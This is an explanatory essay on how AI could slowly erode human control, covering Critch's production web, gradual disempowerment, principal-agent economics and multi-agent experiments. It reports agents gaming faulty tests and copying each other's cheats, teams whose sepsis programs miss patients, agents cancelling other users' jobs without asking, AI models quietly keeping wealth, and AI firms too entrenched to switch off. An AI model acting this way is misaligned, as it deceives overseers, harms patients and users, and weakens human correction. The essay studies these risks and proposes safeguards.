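If each failure of an AI system causes an average of R failures in other systems, and R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including the first. That is 2 failures if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the failures can keep spreading until few systems are left to fail.

The first part requires AI to shape most important decisions, and the second requires it to have a large, fairly independent role in places like law enforcement, the armed forces and infrastructure. Neither requires AI to do every task. Competition matters in both, because Christiano expected any country that held back to fall behind economically and militarily. The final breakdown also requires the loss from removing AI to be so large that people can't fall back on older methods. AI companies already compete fiercely, but the economy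 depends on AI far less than that. Losing it would reduce US output by roughly 1.3%.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a failure in which no AI system rebels. Rival companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, and the most automated firms increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. Eventually these firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

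At first the web makes people rich. It sells them so many cheap goods that courts, which judge monopolies by the harm to consumers, can find no harm. Its firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators have no paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims don't include human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs. The firms keep producing and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

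Critch then changed the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition pushes events the same way whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them. Fixing one company's AI would be like distracting one walker, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each system's aims.

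This story requires much more of the economy than Christiano's does. The web's share of tasks has to approach 100%, including mining, building and repairs, because a single essential task that only people could do would give them a veto. Its firms have to run without human direction, and competition has to be strong enough to make regulation fail in every important country. The loss on removal has to be so high that, in the version with stricter regulators, governments can't shut down the web without a civil war.

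Competition also explains only part of the outcome. An automated firm that did exactly what its shareholders wanted could be just as fast and trade with the same partners, but its shareholders would not want it to deplete the oxygen they need. Such firms might still pollute shared air, but governments have some experience of limiting that. Critch's scenario ends in extinction because he also assumes that the firms' real objectives are opaque parameters, which training has tuned for productive business practices. Most of the firms therefore have the wrong goals from the start, without any rebellion.

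### Gradual disempowerment

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the state even if each AI system had the right goals. Governments need their citizens' work, which pays for much of what the state does. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI could also give that state far more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise and resist. Each loss of influence would make the next more likely. Kulveit and colleagues think the result would be permanent and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

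Economically, this argument depends most on workers' share of income. Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, workers receive 45% of all income, so governments would still rely heavily on them. The argument requires something closer to Trammell and Korinek's case, in which workers' share falls towards zero. The AI systems would need less autonomy than in the production web, because officials could still approve every decision. Competition would discourage any one country from turning back, and removing the systems would only have to cause a larger loss than voters or leaders would accept.

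*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most citizens could lose influence this way, but sees little reason why the leaders of governments and AI companies would lose theirs if AI did what they wanted. On that view, the danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, which calls for different remedies, such as spreading ownership and protecting elections. One of Kulveit's co-authors, answering a similar point in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argued that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve collective action problems. In these problems, each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

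In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that every feedback loop in these stories makes matters worse, as though society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who see their jobs and votes losing value would probably organise, and some trends might reverse. Such resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't make a good outcome likely. Jedlička also thinks that expecting very powerful AI could cause severe social disruption before the AI arrives.

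### What research on delegation predicts

Economists have long studied what happens when someone (the principal) relies on someone else (the agent), such as a lawyer or a fund manager, to act for them, and the agent has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Agents who can hide what they do may collect more than it would otherwise cost to hire them, and economists call the extra an agency rent.

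Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues that Christiano's fears don't fit this research. The models usually assume perfectly rational agents, as clever as agents can be, yet the losses in them are typically modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with less capable ones. If AI did twice as much for people, Hanson would expect the benefits and the losses both to roughly double, leaving people better off.

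One reply is that agents behave partly because someone can punish them, so a child monarch would be at greater risk if the ministers controlled the army. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too*, argued that Hanson's point depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI from abusing its position.

Carlier and Davidson searched the principal-agent literature and consulted economists who work on it. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, and most models assumed that courts would enforce every contract. They concluded that the research does not contradict Christiano's story but has little bearing on it. Hanson objected that he had never called the research strong evidence against the story, and had only put the burden of argument on people who think AI is a radically different case. His demand is reasonable,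 but the lack of disasters in these models is weak evidence of safety, because the models mostly leave out the relevant dangers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for extending the approach to AI systems that delegate to one another.

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the story depends only on ordinary rents. The danger comes from what AI systems later do with them. Suppose AI manages all of humanity's wealth, which grows by 5% a year, and each year quietly keeps 1% of what people own. After 69 years, people are about 14 times as rich, but AI owns half of everything. People made an excellent bargain in terms of wealth, but they have lost half of their influence over the future, and the AI could use its half to fight for the rest.

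This depends on AI systems being able to keep what they take. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people will probably own AI systems and collect the proceeds of their work. Carlier and Davidson add that a system switched off after each job would struggle to save anything.

Grace also tests the general argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. The same reasoning implies that they should have taken over the world, yet most people regard them as a source of serious but manageable problems. If corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to take over, the argument about AI needs to include that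 reason.

The production web in Critch's story, unlike an ordinary corporation, has no employees. A corporation can't poison a river unless employees go along with it, and some of them refuse, resign or call a journalist. Grace's comparison is therefore reassuring about AI that works alongside people, but much less so about firms in which AI does every job. Grace concluded in 2022 that AI catastrophe was a reasonable concern but far from overwhelmingly likely.

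### Whether people could switch it off

Owners can replace software that serves them badly, and governments can ban it. Whether they would do so in time depends on the loss on removal. As a rough guide, switching AI off for a year is worth the cost if

p > L / D

where p is the chance of a disaster that year if AI stays on, L is the share of a year's output lost by switching it off, and D is the damage from the disaster, measured in years of output. If the disaster would cost ten years' output, the thresholds are:

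| Situation | Loss on removal | Chance of disaster that justifies switching off |
|---|---|---|
| United States in 2026, from the survey of time saved | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Extreme scenario for 2030 | About 25% | 2.5% |
| AI does half of all tasks at a hundredth of the old cost, with σ = 0.5 | 70% | 7% |

The more useful AI becomes, the more evidence people need before it makes sense to do without it. Switching it off is least disruptive early on, when there is the least evidence that doing so is necessary. Competition makes switching it off harder. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows by 15% a year while the other abandons AI and grows by 2%, the economy that kept AI will be about 80% larger after five years.

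Firms could reduce their dependence on AI by keeping older methods usable and employing people who know them. But that costs money every year, and a rival that doesn't do it can charge less. Governments could require firms to keep these backups, as they require banks to hold reserves. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some tests and training after their models attacked outside companies, so developers can still halt AI work, but withdrawing AI from a hospital system or a power grid would be much harder.

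### Groups of agents in experiments

Researchers can test whether AI systems behave worse in groups than alone, although no experiment can reproduce a whole economy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated by writing code that recognised the faulty test and produced the wrong answer needed to pass it.

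Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After that, seeing other agents cheat made a large difference:

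| What the agent had seen | Cheated | Cheated without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% |
| An accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, before a new problem | 70% | 32% |
| Only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, before a new problem | 39% | 32% |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2% |

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents could see one cheater but no verdict on its code, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once agents could see in the record that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

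These results don't apply to every model. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on the second problem. Cheating can spread between agents, but how far depends on the model and on what the system rewards.

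Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a less obvious failure, in which each agent does its own job but none takes responsibility for the overall result. In one task, AI had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the AI had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

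A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or testing a team on a different task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

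Srinivasan and colleagues say the main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem when they noticed it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4, though they explained less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models may behave differently.

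The agents in both studies had a common goal, but in most of an economy agents wouldn't. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. It covers four settings with shared resources: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for software changes. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

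Some agents did too little. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models overstepped instead, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without asking about 4 to 7 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so scoring agents on total output would have rewarded it.

Simple changes prevented many of the failures. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the group orders, 73% of failed runs succeeded when payment was blocked until an agent had read its messages, compared with about 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. No single change worked everywhere, and a real market may have nobody with the authority to impose such changes.

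Groups can also fail because their members think too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared limited capacity for eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about 5.1. The different numbers apparently gave identical agents a reason to make different choices. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that shared faults are hard to spot, because a manager who sees several copies reach the same wrong answer may take their agreement as confirmation.

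### From experiments to an economy

The experiments support some steps in the stories better than others. Vaid's agents learned to satisfy a faulty measure, as in the first part of Christiano's story, and the teams that built the sepsis program show how a harm can end up being no one's responsibility. But none of the experiments tested whether AI seeks influence for its own sake, whether automated firms would drift away from serving human needs, or whether people could manage without those firms.

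A real economy also has protections that the simulations mostly lacked. The researchers sharing a computing budget had no prices for judging whose job was worth most, and no agent risked losing a customer or going to court. But the experiments lasted only hours or days, with groups of at most a few hundred agents. Bad habits would have much longer to spread in a real economy, and customers might pay for faulty work for years before anyone noticed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that groups can cause harm outside a simulation, although a cybersecurity test is also very different from ordinary business.

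For most of these failures, the remedies have more to do with how people organise AI than with any one model. Which remedy matters most depends on the form AI takes:

| Picture of AI | Central failure | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One general system | It hides its aims until nobody can stop it | Thorough testing and strict limits on what it can access |
| Many specialised services | Each does its part and nobody checks the whole | Someone responsible for the whole, with the power to change any part |
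| Digital workers | Copies share a flaw or learn to cheat from one another | Models from several developers, and hidden tests before anyone accepts the work |
| Firms staffed by AI | They drift from human needs and become too important to switch off | Outside audits, shared rules that limit competitive pressure, and working alternatives |
| Ordinary technology | Organisations use AI to pursue bad measures | Better measures, legal liability and automatic cut-offs |
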